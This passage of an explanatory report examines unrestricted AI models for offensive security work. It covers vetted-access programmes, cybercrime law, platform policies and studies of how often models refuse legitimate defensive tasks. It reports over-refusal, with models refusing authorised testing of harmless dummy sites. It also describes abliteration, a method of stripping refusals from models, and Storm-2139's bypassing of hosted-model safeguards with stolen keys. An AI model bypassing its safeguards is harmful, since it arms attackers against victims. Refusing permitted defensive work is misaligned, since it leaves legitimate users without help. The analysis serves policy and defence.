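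How much that extra help matters depends on who gets it first. Wright reported that in October 2026, website owners around the world took their sites offline while they installed the fix for the PHP flaws. In a race like that, a few hours' lead is valuable to attackers and defenders alike. The providers' reply is a good reason to sell to defenders who lack other options, but not to sell without checking whether buyers are defenders.

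## The case for verified access to stronger models

OpenAI and Anthropic check who a security customer is before they reduce a model's refusals. Like Abliteration, they are responding to the complaint that many defenders have met high refusal rates on the leading models, which Axios reported in *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). A model can't tell a hospital's engineer from a thief from their requests alone, so the companies gather other evidence, such as a passport, a company registration or proof of past security work. Their remedy is narrower than Abliteration's because they relax safeguards only for people who pass these checks, and only for security work.

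The argument matters most for the strongest models, which attackers can't simply download. If a laboratory refuses all exploit work, defenders lose the best tool for finding flaws, but if it answers everyone, attackers gain that tool too. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes how the company's researchers used a specialist model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, to find two previously unknown flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code. An attacker with the same model might have found the flaws first, and could have combined them to break through one of Chrome's protective barriers. OpenAI told Google privately, and Google issued a fix.

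### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

In April 2026 OpenAI planned to expand its Trusted Access for Cyber programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). The company now calls it Daybreak Access. Since August it has had two tiers: Daybreak Blue for defensive work such as malware analysis, and Daybreak Red for penetration testing and exploit development.

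Individuals can apply only for Blue. OpenAI requires them to be at least 18, pay for a plan, register a hardware security key (a small device that proves the person signing in owns the account) and then verify their identity. Without the key requirement, a criminal could get around the identity check by stealing an approved researcher's password.

Organisations follow a longer procedure, set out in OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*. The applicant fills in a form about its security capabilities, the work it wants help with and the account it will use. Persona, an identity-checking company, verifies the business, and OpenAI then decides which tier, if any, to grant. After approval, the reduced refusals stay off until an administrator turns them on for particular staff or projects, so a company can give access only to its penetration testers.

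The organisation also accepts a contract. The August 2026 terms appear in English in OpenAI's *Kërko akses të besuar për sigurinë kibernetike*, the Albanian-language edition of the application form. They allow the organisation's own staff to do defensive and authorised work, including malware analysis, vulnerability research and planning for red-team exercises. Giving false information on the form, or failing to tell OpenAI in writing when the information goes out of date, is a material breach, meaning one serious enough to justify ending the contract.

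Customers may not share or sell their access without OpenAI's written consent, and they must report suspected misuse immediately. OpenAI can suspend them at its sole discretion, without a refund. If a customer breaks the terms and a third party makes OpenAI pay for the damage, the customer must reimburse OpenAI. The usual cap on the customer's liability doesn't apply in that case. Government users accept further terms that rule out offensive operations.

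The benefit to a customer depends heavily on the tier. OpenAI tested its GPT-5.6 models on advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or chaining several exploits together. The ordinary model, GPT-5.6 Sol, completed 1.5% of them without Blue access and 2.0% with it. Blue removes the filters around the model but not the refusal training in its parameters, which was enough to stop nearly every request in this test. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI trained to refuse less and offers only through Red, completed 95.0%. OpenAI chose requests near the offensive end of security work, so Blue may still help a lot with analysing malware or checking a fix.

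The newest models follow a similar pattern. At the end of November 2026, OpenAI reduced refusals under Blue on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but generally required Red for its stronger Astra models. GPT-6 Cyber, released on November 5, requires separate approval on top of Red. OpenAI trained it to find exploitable flaws while staying within the limits researchers set, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber*.

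### Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program

In October 2026 Anthropic replaced its single level of vetted access with three tiers, called Defense, Red Team and Specialized. It asks individual applicants for a government photo ID and sometimes a live selfie. Organisations supply their legal name, address and registration number. Every applicant describes the security work, and organisations also attest that they protect their accounts, for example by replacing their software's access keys at least every seven days.

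Applicants for Red Team Access must show that they do offensive testing. A testing firm needs one recognised credential, such as an accreditation or a recent credit in the CVE list, the public catalogue of software flaws. A smaller firm without such a credential can qualify if it has been in business for at least a year, describes its services publicly, has at least two certified testers and produces evidence of recent client work.

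An in-house red team must confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. This addresses permission, which a model can't verify from a request alone. But the confirmation is a general promise, and Anthropic would have to take the customer's word that a test on any particular target was approved.

Specialized Access is for testing systems such as power grids and interbank transfers. Anthropic reviews those applications together with the US government.

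Customers who use Claude through Google's cloud apply to the same programme, link their Google project to it and agree to share data with Anthropic. The arrangement does not cover Google's own Gemini models.

The table gives the tiers as they stood around the start of December 2026.

| Tier | Who may apply | Main work covered | Newest models with fewer refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Malware analysis, incident response, checking flaws and fixes | GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna |
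| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | Penetration tests, red teaming, exploit development | GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol; GPT-6 Cyber with separate approval |
| Anthropic, Defense | Individuals and organisations | Malware analysis, incident response, checking flaws | Mythos 5.2, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 |
| Anthropic, Red Team | Organisations, up to 75 users | Penetration tests, red teaming, exploit development | Same as Defense |
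| Anthropic, Specialized | Organisations, up to 25 users | High-risk tests of critical infrastructure | Same as Defense |

Anthropic's entry tier reduces refusals on the company's most capable security models, while Blue leaves the standard safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra. Neither company gives the number of applicants, approvals or rejections on its programme pages, so outsiders can't tell how selective the programmes are.

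### What stays refused, and who can still intervene

Approved customers still get refusals. In every tier, Anthropic prohibits extortion, mass destruction of data, denial-of-service attacks (which overload a system until it stops working) and any request with stated malicious intent. In September, Anthropic (2026) told a customer that it would keep blocking ransomware development whatever the customer's status in the programme.

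Verified access also relaxes only the computer security safeguards. Anthropic's biology safeguards still apply in full to a verified penetration tester, who has no professional need for help with pathogens. Abliteration's exclusions, by contrast, don't cover biology.

The laboratories can also act after the sale, which matters because an identity check can't show what a customer will do later. Anthropic keeps records and can narrow or withdraw access if they reveal misuse. OpenAI concedes in *Request Daybreak Access* that its checks won't prevent all misuse, and it relies on its other safeguards to reduce the risk further. Cracken offers its unrestricted model only under contract for similar reasons.

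### Slow and unexplained decisions

Verified access helps in an emergency only if the team already has it. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access applications in two days and Red Team Access applications in two weeks, though high demand was slowing Red Team reviews in December 2026. If Hugging Face's staff had applied when hosted models blocked them in July, they would probably have finished the analysis with their open-weight model before getting a decision.

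OpenAI's onboarding guide sets no deadline. When an individual's verification fails, OpenAI doesn't let its support staff overrule the result or describe the checks behind it, so an honest researcher may not know what to correct. OpenAI also removed some individuals' Blue access because of its own technical error, then apologised and asked them to reapply, without guaranteeing they would get it back.

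Some secrecy is reasonable, because a detailed explanation of a failed check would help an impostor pass the next one. But a laboratory can still tell applicants a good deal, as Anthropic does. It publishes the evidence it accepts, lets rejected applicants try again after seven days, and gives people waiting for a higher tier access to any lower tier they qualify for. Approved customers can use a form to contest wrongly blocked requests.

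### Independent researchers and small firms

Neither company accepts applications from individuals for its offensive tiers. An independent researcher who writes exploits to prove that flaws are real may therefore pass every check open to them and still have the model refuse the main part of their work. A consultant working alone would also not meet Anthropic's requirement for two certified testers, although a recent CVE credit in the firm's name could be enough instead.

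The hospital's engineer is a borderline case because the engineer wants a proof-of-concept exploit in order to check a repair. OpenAI places checking a repair in Blue but writing the exploit in Red. Anthropic similarly places validating flaws under Defense Access and developing exploits under Red Team Access. To get the higher tier, the hospital would need a testing team with certificates or other evidence of its work, which most hospitals probably don't have.

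The security requirements add some inconvenience. Forrester's *OpenAI Makes Hardware Passkeys Mandatory For Its Highest-End Cyber Model* warns that automated work could stop if a person has to be present to use the key. OpenAI applies the passkey rule to individual applicants and has a separate procedure for organisations, so the inconvenience falls on the researchers who already get the lower tier.

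The laboratories reply that small organisations can benefit without having access themselves. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) describes an arrangement in which approved companies such as Accenture, PwC and NCC Group use the models on their clients' systems, but the clients never get direct access. Anthropic's code-scanning product, Claude Security, uses Mythos 5 to search a customer's own code and returns the flaws with suggested fixes, according to *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*.

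OpenAI also announced a $1 billion programme in September 2026 for water utilities, community banks, local governments, open-source maintainers and others that can't afford its tools. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts $1bn behind cyber defence for water utilities and community banks* notes that the $1 billion consists of credits, access and training rather than cash.

These answers work well for the hospital, which can hire an approved company to test its server. They help a small testing firm much less, because it now has to compete for that contract against a large consultancy with a better model. Anthropic lets firms of any size apply to serve clients once they have been admitted to its programme, provided that their own staff operate Claude and review what the client receives. By December it had also begun accepting applications from admitted firms for defensive products whose users can't direct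 the model.

### Who counts as a defender

Weidmann's objection that selective access entrenches the powerful has some merit, because the laboratories have wide discretion to decide who is a defender. OpenAI considers an applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem", a standard that could favour a large company over an unknown researcher. Anthropic considers the laws where an organisation operates and the risk that someone could force it to hand over access. It is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers, whereas OpenAI has a government track that can admit defence contractors for approved defensive work, so the same contractor could count as a defender at one company and not at the other.

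Access also depends on location, and OpenAI doesn't offer Daybreak in every region. The FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind the standard for OpenAI's hardware keys, reported that the company was tightening restrictions on high-risk organisations and jurisdictions. A foreign electricity company's access to Anthropic's highest tier depends partly on how the US government views that company.

The laboratories also have a financial interest in whom they admit. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI regards sales to defenders as a critical source of revenue. The company declined to name the small group that then had full access to Astra's security capabilities. OpenAI says no purchase or contract guarantees admission to Daybreak, but outsiders can't check how evenly it applies that rule without knowing who was admitted and who wasn't.

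Anthropic partly limits its discretion by accepting credentials that other bodies award, such as Britain's CHECK accreditation for penetration testers. A firm can earn one without Anthropic's approval, and a customer or journalist can look it up. If laboratories admitted every firm with such a credential, they would have much less room for favouritism. But Anthropic currently warns that meeting the listed requirements doesn't guarantee approval.

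### Clients' secrets

Retained conversations can expose clients' secrets, as with Pingu's logs. A penetration tester may also have promised a client not to leave copies with another company. Anthropic keeps business customers' data for 30 days when they use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, as Axios reported in *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). By default, the verification programme also requires that people can review automated warnings of misuse.

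Anthropic exempts some organisations, letting them use the programme with zero retention for internal work. It is also preparing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a system that will let eligible organisations keep the records in cloud storage they control. The system was not yet generally available at the start of December 2026.

OpenAI has tried to monitor for misuse without reading customers' conversations. *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes its method, Private Safety Processing, in which software examines related requests together to catch attacks split across them. The content stays on the customer's infrastructure, or on OpenAI's in encrypted form with keys that only the customer holds. If the software detects possible misuse, OpenAI learns the type of activity and its severity. The customer gets the full alert and can decide whether to show OpenAI the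 conversation.

That protects clients much better than ordinary retention, but some false alarms are likely. To clear its name, a wrongly flagged testing firm might have to reveal the material it promised to keep secret. Independent researchers on personal ChatGPT plans don't have this protection at all, because zero retention has never applied to those plans, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*.

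## The case for restricting the services, and what law and platforms already forbid

Critics of unrestricted model services don't want sellers alone to decide who can buy them. After Abliteration released its GLM-5.3 product, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, wrote that it was alarming to see US companies "commercializing access to dangerous capabilities without any regulation", as Wright reported. Several countries punish people who supply tools for computer crime, but these laws depend mostly on what the supplier intended or believed. A company that sells a general-purpose model to security teams probably doesn't break them.

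### What hosting adds to a published model

The providers say attackers already have unrestricted models. Critics reply that many attackers would need a hosting service to run a large one. For example, the Chinese lab Moonshot published the parameters of Kimi K3 in July 2026, but the model has 2.8 trillion of them, far too many for a home computer.

George Kurtz, chief executive of the security company CrowdStrike, told a conference in Barcelona in November 2026 that open-weight models were getting almost as good as the best closed ones. He said leading capability "is available to anyone, regardless of intent, with no guardrails". CrowdStrike sells protection against the attacks he warned about, so he has a commercial interest in the warning.

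Some independent evidence supports taking it seriously. Stokel-Walker cites Anthropic tests in which GLM-5.3 wrote working exploits for known browser flaws in 12% of attempts. If each attempt had the same independent chance of success, ten attempts would produce at least one working exploit about 72% of the time. The real figure for any one flaw is often lower, because some flaws are much harder to exploit than others. In separate tests, GLM-5.3 complied with every harmful request once its safeguards were removed.

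Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, called the free distribution of altered models "a natural magnet for the bad guys". He also accepts that the models help professionals investigate flaws, according to a Taiwanese news report, *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* (何, 2026). He mainly objects that everyone can get them, and checks on customers could address this without a ban.

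Critics also object that nobody can recall a published model once people have downloaded copies. Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, thinks the benefits of altered models don't outweigh their risks, partly for this reason. Andy Arditi, whose research led to abliteration, would prefer that users be able to customise models without removing every safeguard.

A published model cannot be recalled, but this is a stronger argument against publishing a dangerous model than against hosting one. Closing Abliteration would not delete GLM-5.3 from anyone's computer. Once a model is public, though, the companies that host it are among the few that can still refuse a customer.

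Counterterrorism researchers have therefore proposed obligations across the supply chain. Developers would try to remove their own models' refusals before publishing the parameters, and report how easy it was. Model repositories and cloud companies would also have duties, and companies that run models for others would check customers who use altered models on a large scale.

Such a rule could cover many sellers at once. Ejaaz Amahadeen, an investor and podcast host, expects Abliteration's release to create a "grey market" of companies offering similar access. They would all need powerful processors, and most would probably rent them. A company that rents out processors can see who is paying and how much computing they use, but usually not whether the model refuses any requests. To find out, it would have to ask the customer or inspect the customer's work, which may be confidential.

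### The Budapest Convention

Countries had to decide how to treat dual-use hacking tools long before language models existed. Article 6 of the Budapest Convention, a 2001 treaty on cybercrime, requires countries to punish people who make, sell or otherwise make available a device, including a computer program, "designed or adapted primarily" for offences such as breaking into computers.

The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report* describes how the drafters chose the word "primarily". They considered covering only tools designed exclusively for crime, but prosecutors could rarely have proved that a tool was designed for nothing else. They also rejected covering every tool and relying on the supplier's intent alone. "Primarily" was a compromise meant to leave out most dual-use tools.

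Supplying a tool that meets the "primarily" test is a crime only if the supplier specifically intends that someone use it to commit an offence. Article 6 also excludes tools for authorised testing or for protecting a computer system.

Abliteration adapts a program, and the Council of Europe explains that "making available" includes placing a device online for others to use, which could cover a hosted model. But abliteration removes refusals on every subject, and the company sells the result to content moderators and software developers as well as red teams. A prosecutor would therefore struggle to show that the model's main purpose was breaking into computers. The case would be easier against someone who advertised the same model on a criminal forum as a tool for stealing passwords, because the advertisement would be evidence of purpose and intent.

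### Britain's test of belief

British law goes further. The Police and Justice Act 2006 added section 3A to the Computer Misuse Act, creating three offences with a maximum sentence of two years. One is making or supplying an article intending it to be used in a computer crime, and another is obtaining an article for such use.

The remaining offence matters most for an openly marketed service. Under the heading *Computer misuse offences*, the statute makes it a crime to supply an article "believing that it is likely to be used" to commit or assist a computer offence. The supplier doesn't have to intend that use, and the article doesn't have to be designed mainly for crime. An article can be any program or electronic data.

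Under the UK's Computer Misuse Act, prosecutors have to prove that the supplier of an article believed criminal use was likely, and suspicion isn't enough. The Act doesn't define "likely". In its guidance, *Computer Misuse Act*, the Crown Prosecution Service tells prosecutors to look at what the article does and how much thought the supplier gave to who would use it. One example contrasts circulating an article to a closed, vetted list of security professionals with posting it openly. Prosecutors also consider whether the article has wide legitimate use, whether the supplier sells it through legitimate commercial channels, and whether it was developed solely for crime.

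On these factors, Abliteration's case is helped by its open sales and advertising of lawful uses, but it doesn't check customers' identities as standard, so its customer list is hardly closed or vetted. Cracken's contract customers are closer to a vetted list, depending on how carefully Cracken checks them.

Hosting also makes it harder to decide what "likely" means. Suppose each customer has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being a criminal. If a company sells separate copies of a program to 1,000 customers, each copy has a 0.1% chance of reaching a criminal. If all 1,000 customers use the same hosted model, the chance that at least one is a criminal is about 63%. A court could treat the hosted model as a single article and find criminal use likely, even though almost every customer was honest. It could also consider each supply of access separately and find criminal use unlikely.

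The exploit code that the model writes may also count as an article. With zero retention, the company never reads that code and can more easily say that it had no belief about how the customer would use it. A company that finds ransomware in its logs and keeps serving the customer would have a much weaker defense. The law could therefore give sellers a reason not to check what their models write, even though critics want them to check.

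British courts have punished people who sold attacks as a service. In one case summarised by the Crown Prosecution Service, a teenager created a program that overloads websites, used it himself and charged others to use it. Users launched about 1.7 million attacks. He admitted unauthorised access and impairing computers, and the Court of Appeal set his sentence at 21 months. His program had little legitimate use compared with a language model, and his own attacks made his intent easy to prove.

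### Germany's test of purpose

Section 202c of the German Criminal Code punishes people who prepare certain computer offences by making, selling or distributing programs whose purpose is to commit them. Administrators use many of the same programs to check their own networks, so security professionals worried that they were breaking the law.

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court narrowed the offence in *2 BvR 2233/07* (2009). It held that a program is covered only if someone developed or modified it with the intention of using it for the listed crimes, and if there are objective signs of that intention. A program isn't illegal just because a criminal could use it. The Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, quotes this central passage in a conference presentation. The court found that most of the tools in the complaints weren't covered, and that the people who complained lacked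 the necessary intent in any case.

Abliteration is a modification, so under this test a court would ask why the company made it. The company advertises phishing messages and ways to move through a network after a break-in, which might count as objective signs of a criminal purpose. But it presents these as uses for authorised red teams, and it has an ordinary commercial reason for removing refusals on all subjects, so the German test probably protects the company better than the British one.

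### US law looks for participation in the crime

US federal law has no general offence of supplying a hacking tool. When the United States ratified the Budapest Convention in 2006, it reserved the right not to apply Article 6 to tools for damaging data or disrupting systems. Prosecutors usually have to show that a seller conspired with customers or helped them commit a particular crime.

Sellers can be convicted even when they describe their product as legitimate. In 2018 Colton Grubbs of Kentucky pleaded guilty to conspiring to access computers unlawfully. He had sold LuminosityLink, a program for controlling computers remotely, and claimed it was for system administrators. He admitted knowing that some customers used it on victims' computers, and he had advised customers on how to do so.

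Knowing that some buyers are criminals is often not enough by itself to make a seller legally responsible for their crimes. In 2025 the US Supreme Court unanimously rejected a lawsuit in which Mexico accused American gunmakers of aiding illegal sales. Mexico alleged that the manufacturers kept supplying dealers despite knowing that some of them broke the law. The court said this didn't plausibly show that the manufacturers had taken part in the dealers' crimes.

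A model host that answers everyone and never reads the conversations looks more like those gunmakers than like Grubbs. That would change if its staff helped a customer break into a named company. But a hosted model can give the kind of advice Grubbs gave without any employee knowing. It is unclear whether a court would treat the model's advice as the company's own help, or how anyone could use that advice to prove the company's intent.

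### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act regulates anyone who puts a general-purpose model on the European market, including companies based elsewhere, whether or not they meant to help criminals. Providers must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training material.

Providers of the most capable models, which the Act classes as posing systemic risk, must also test the models, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

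A company that changes someone else's model can become its provider and take on duties for the change. In July 2025, the European Commission published guidelines on when this happens. The main numerical test is whether the change used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model. For a model that took 3 × 10²⁵ operations to train, the threshold would be 10²⁵ operations.

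Abliteration uses a tiny fraction of that. In a simple version, the operator runs the model on harmful and harmless requests, compares its internal activity and edits the parameters linked to refusal. If the model uses 40 billion parameters per token, running it on 1,000 requests of 100 tokens each takes about 8 × 10¹⁵ operations, roughly a billionth of the threshold. Even if the operator tried hundreds of variations, the total would be far below the threshold.

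Abliteration therefore doesn't make a company the model's provider under the numerical test. But the Commission calls that test indicative. The test is meant to identify a significant change in the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Removing refusals may greatly increase the risk while using almost no computing power, so the Commission has grounds to treat it differently from an ordinary small modification.

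If the Commission did so for a model with systemic risk, the seller would have to assess and reduce the risks it had added. It could perhaps do this with filters or checks on customers, but it would struggle to comply if it sold the model to anyone, without such controls. Under the numerical test alone, a company could remove all of a model's refusals for a few dollars without taking on new duties, even though an expensive effort to make the model safer could trigger them.

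### US policy on open models

The United States has no comparable rule for altered models. An executive order of June 2, 2026 directed federal agencies to set up a voluntary review of powerful models before release. Under the framework that followed in August, the largest American developers can give the government new models for a safety check. Wright reports that all open-source models are exempt, and that as of early September, no other federal policy required developers to build specific safeguards into their models.

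Removing the exemption might not affect Abliteration, which isn't one of the largest developers and alters models after other companies have released them. A review of GLM-5.3 with its safeguards in place could also miss what the model would do without them, unless the reviewers removed its refusals themselves.

State law leaves a similar gap. California's 2025 law on frontier AI puts its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A California startup that sells access for $20 a month probably earns far less than that.

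Federal policy may become stricter. TechRadar's *In a twist of irony* reported that the Hugging Face break-in had renewed a dispute in Washington over open-weight models while the country was considering a ban. In *When Guardrails Go Wrong*, Andrew Ng argues that closed-model companies are lobbying against open-weight competitors to protect their businesses. The security concern could still be valid, but that motive is a reason to ask whether a proposed rule targets models that cause harm or just cheaper ones.

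A rule's reach also depends on whether it targets publication or hosting. An American ban on publishing open-weight models wouldn't stop Z.ai from publishing one in China, but a rule on hosting would apply to Abliteration in Palo Alto, whichever country its base model came from.

### Microsoft's case against Storm-2139

Companies can also sue sellers of unrestricted access who misuse the companies' computers. Microsoft sued a group it calls Storm-2139, in a case it made public in January 2025. According to Microsoft, the group collected customers' access keys that had leaked online and used them to get into Microsoft-hosted AI services. Members then built tools to bypass the safeguards and resold the access with instructions for making harmful images, including sexual images of celebrities.

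The group ran a kind of wrapper that could leave the owners of the stolen keys with the bills. Microsoft accused its operators of breaking federal computer-crime law, among other things. A federal court in Virginia allowed Microsoft to seize a website central to the operation. In February Microsoft named four defendants, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam, and said the seizure had led some members of the group to blame one another.

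The case shows that a host can disrupt sellers even when they live in several countries and use aliases. Microsoft could do so because the group relied on its computers and on stolen keys. A host would have a weaker legal claim, probably mainly for breach of contract, against a wrapper that paid for its own account.

Abliteration hosts open-weight models itself, so it doesn't need stolen keys. Z.ai couldn't easily sue over the GLM-5.3 product either, because the model's licence allows commercial reuse. Microsoft's approach therefore works best against wrappers and does little about altered open-weight models.

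### What Hugging Face forbids and what it removes

Hugging Face can remove altered models from its website even if they are legal. Its content policy as of May 2026, reproduced in ConductAtlas' *Platform Abuse and Security Violations*, prohibits content "designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access to systems or devices" and content that attempts to generate malicious code.

Like the Budapest Convention, the first rule applies according to what the content was designed to do. The second rule could be much broader. Most models that can write a good penetration-testing tool can also write malware, so a literal reading of the rule could cover ordinary coding models as well as altered ones.

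In early October 2026 Hugging Face removed a version of GLM-5.3 labelled "abliterated for offensive cyber" in its name, which an account called Audnai had uploaded. The account's name matches that of Audn.ai, the company behind Pingu Unchained. In November Stokel-Walker found that the account still offered another abliterated version of GLM-5.3. Audnai reported that this version refused only 7.5% of harmful requests in its tests. Users had to accept conditions before they could download the files.

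Models from other accounts also stayed online. One uploader described a GLM-5.3 derivative as built for offensive cybersecurity and claimed to have tested its ability to produce working ransomware and keyloggers, which secretly record what a victim types. Hugging Face didn't answer Stokel-Walker's questions about why it had removed one model and left others.

If the models differed only in their labels, the removal may have achieved little, because an uploader can rename a model without changing its parameters. Removing models that are openly advertised for attacks could still make them harder for beginners to find, but it could also lead uploaders to describe them more discreetly. A consistent policy would have to consider what a model does and who can get it.

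Hugging Face's *Announcing our new Community Policy* centres on consent and favours settling disputes between users and the people who publish content. This suits a complaint from someone whose photograph appears without permission, but it is less useful for an exploit-writing model, because the eventual victim doesn't know the model exists and has no reason to complain until after an attack.

GitHub, where programmers share code, has a more detailed policy on dual-use security material. When attackers use the site to distribute malware or exploits in an active campaign, GitHub usually restricts the content by putting it behind a login. It tries to make restrictions temporary, contacts the project's owners where possible and lets them appeal. GitHub can often connect a piece of malware to a particular attack. This would be much harder for Hugging Face, because a downloaded model can write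 different code for every user and its output isn't labeled with its source.

### Legitimate testers and broad laws

Security professionals have opposed broad tool offences for almost as long as these laws have existed. Virus Bulletin's *Guidelines issued for UK hacker tool ban* (2008) reports that after Britain passed section 3A, many in the industry feared it would cover useful research tools, and the government issued guidelines in response to their lobbying. A reader commenting on Light Blue Touchpaper's *Hacking tool guidance finally appears* asked whether a British website could still offer BackTrack, a popular free collection of security-testing tools.

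When prosecutors updated their guidance in 2020, CyberUp Campaign's *Updated prosecutorial guidance ‘does not provide certainty’* (2020) welcomed the change but argued that researchers needed a new law. Guidance affects which cases prosecutors bring, and it can change without a vote in Parliament. A researcher deciding whether to publish a tool has to predict how a future prosecutor will apply the guidance.

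German professionals have similar worries despite the 2009 ruling. *Modernisierung des Computerstrafrechts* (2026), an entry in the German parliament's lobbying register from the Gesellschaft für Informatik, Germany's informatics society, says that section 202c makes it very difficult for researchers to prove their work is legitimate. A separate paper by the Gesellschaft für Informatik (2026) contrasts this with EU rules that require companies to report vulnerabilities. VDA's *Anpassung des Strafrechts bzgl. der Durchführung von Cybersecuritytests* says that carmakers must meet security requirements for their products but see a criminal risk in penetration tests.

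A German reform proposal in 2024 would have changed two related offences but left section 202c unchanged. According to heise online's *CCC*, the then justice minister thought ethical hackers would no longer face any risk because they lacked the intent the offence required, but the Chaos Computer Club wanted the reform to go further. The next government also promised legal certainty for researchers, and the head of Germany's cybersecurity agency called for them to be safe from prosecution. However, the justice ministry had still not delivered the reform when heise online's *Hacker Paragraph* reported on it in early 2026.

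A new offence of selling an "unrestricted model" could cause even more uncertainty. Some open-weight models never had refusal training, so a ban could cover models that nobody has altered. If the law instead set a minimum refusal rate, sellers could train their models to refuse a few obvious requests and still help with break-ins. It would be easier to require hosts to check customers before selling them offensive security help. Lawmakers wouldn't have to decide which models count as unrestricted, though they would still have to define the help that triggers a check.

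### Where customers would go after a ban

A ban might send customers to foreign or hidden suppliers. Fortune's *Hugging Face turns to Chinese open source AI* (2026) describes Hugging Face's switch to a Chinese model in July. The company switched in response to refusals, not a ban, but other defenders might do the same if the services they use became illegal.

A small security firm without Hugging Face's hardware would need a foreign host, which would then receive malware samples from the firm's clients and details of their unfixed flaws. The firm might have no practical way to enforce the host's privacy promises.

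Closing the American service could also deprive police of evidence. They can ask a court to order a company in Palo Alto to hand over payment records and account timestamps, even if it stores no prompts, but an anonymous seller abroad can ignore the order. The closure would change little for established criminals who already buy from such sellers.

Still, some would-be attackers wouldn't follow the service abroad. They might not know where to look, might not trust an anonymous seller, or might give up when the first alternative failed. A rule requiring American hosts to check customers would put the same obstacle in their way, but a hospital or small security firm that passed the check could keep using a supplier it could sue.

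## How often ordinary models refuse legitimate security work

Measured refusal rates for legitimate security work range from under 1% to 100%. The rate depends on the model, how closely the work resembles a real attack, and what the researchers count as a refusal. A service that never refuses is much more useful to defenders if they usually face the higher rates.

### Requests from a live competition

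Early tests of false refusals, such as XSTest and CyberSecEval 2, used questions that researchers had made up. For *Defensive Refusal Bias*, a team at the data company Scale AI used 2,390 requests from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which students defend working computer systems against professional attackers. The team counted every request as legitimate because it came from a sanctioned defensive exercise.

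Three models from 2024 refused 12.2% of the requests overall. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and the open-weight Llama 3.3 6.6%. By type of task, the refusal rate was 43.8% for system hardening (changing a computer's settings to make it harder to attack), 34.3% for malware analysis, 22.7% for vulnerability assessment and 18.9% for incident response. The models refused no requests about analysing logs.

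These figures are probably too high. The team's software counted an answer as a refusal if it contained any phrase from a list, such as "could be used for", which can easily appear in a helpful explanation of a command. When three of the researchers checked 200 answers by hand, they found refusals in 35%, while the software had found them in 50%.

### Whole jobs instead of single questions

Several studies that gave models a complete security task found far fewer refusals. In *PentestEval* (2025), models refused 6 of 648 requests (0.93%) to write or revise an exploit, and no requests at earlier stages, such as gathering and sorting weaknesses. Two of the six refusals came from GPT-OSS-120b, the kind of model that Audn.ai altered to make Pingu Unchained.

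Zabihi and Pelaseyed (2026), in *Abliterated, but Better?*, tested whether removing refusals helps a model complete security tasks. They compared ordinary and abliterated versions of two open-weight models, GLM-5.3-Flash and the DeepSeek model on which Abliteration built its cheaper product. The abliterated versions came from publishers other than Abliteration. The tasks were 78 attacks on known flaws in web applications and 120 exercises in reproducing a software flaw from a description.

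The abliterated GLM model reproduced 36 of the 120 flaws, and the ordinary one reproduced 22. In the other three comparisons, the differences were small enough to be due to chance. On the web attacks, for example, the ordinary DeepSeek model succeeded 17 times and the abliterated one 14 times. The abliterated GLM model's advantage reversed when outside hosting companies ran their own copies on the same 120 exercises, and the ordinary version solved 69 while the abliterated version solved 56.

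Zabihi and Pelaseyed also had an AI model look for refusals in excerpts from 650 runs by the ordinary models, and it found none. However, it could have missed some, because 296 of the excerpts contained no prose written by the tested model.

A larger study of smaller models also found that refusals explained little of the difference between ordinary and less restricted models. *Measuring Safety Alignment Effects in Autonomous Security Agents* (David and Gervais, 2026) recorded 1,500 attempts at security tasks in isolated test environments. Google's 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 succeeded in 1 of 150 attempts, and a less restricted version succeeded in 21 of 150. But neither version refused anything, and the less restricted one was also better at ordinary programming. In the Qwen and Llama model families, the ordinary version did slightly better.

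### Where refusals are common

The leading hosted models can be much stricter. In *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents*, Jones, Dziemian and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to attack dummy websites that appeared under the addresses of real ones. The attacks would have harmed nobody, but GPT-5.2, GPT-5.1 Codex and Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused every time, and Claude Opus 4.5 refused 85% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused only 13% of the time, so a tester blocked by one company's model could have got help from another's.

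Models that were strict in the dummy test weren't always cautious elsewhere. Jones and colleagues also built tests around real websites in government, healthcare, power and transport, which they think models should always refuse to attack. Six of the eight models, including both Claude models, refused in at most 5% of those runs.

OpenAI's own test of advanced offensive requests had a similar result, with its ordinary GPT-5.6 Sol completing only 1.5% of them. Together with the dummy-site results, this suggests that exploit writers who rely on the best hosted models face a serious obstacle. The figure doesn't apply to someone who mostly reads logs or repairs code.

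### Whether it helps to state that the work is authorised

In the competition data, models refused 21.8% of requests that mentioned authorisation or a defensive role, and 11.6% of the others. The rate rose to 50% when such a request also contained a word like "exploit" or "payload", but that was only about five refusals in about ten requests, judging from the study's published percentages.

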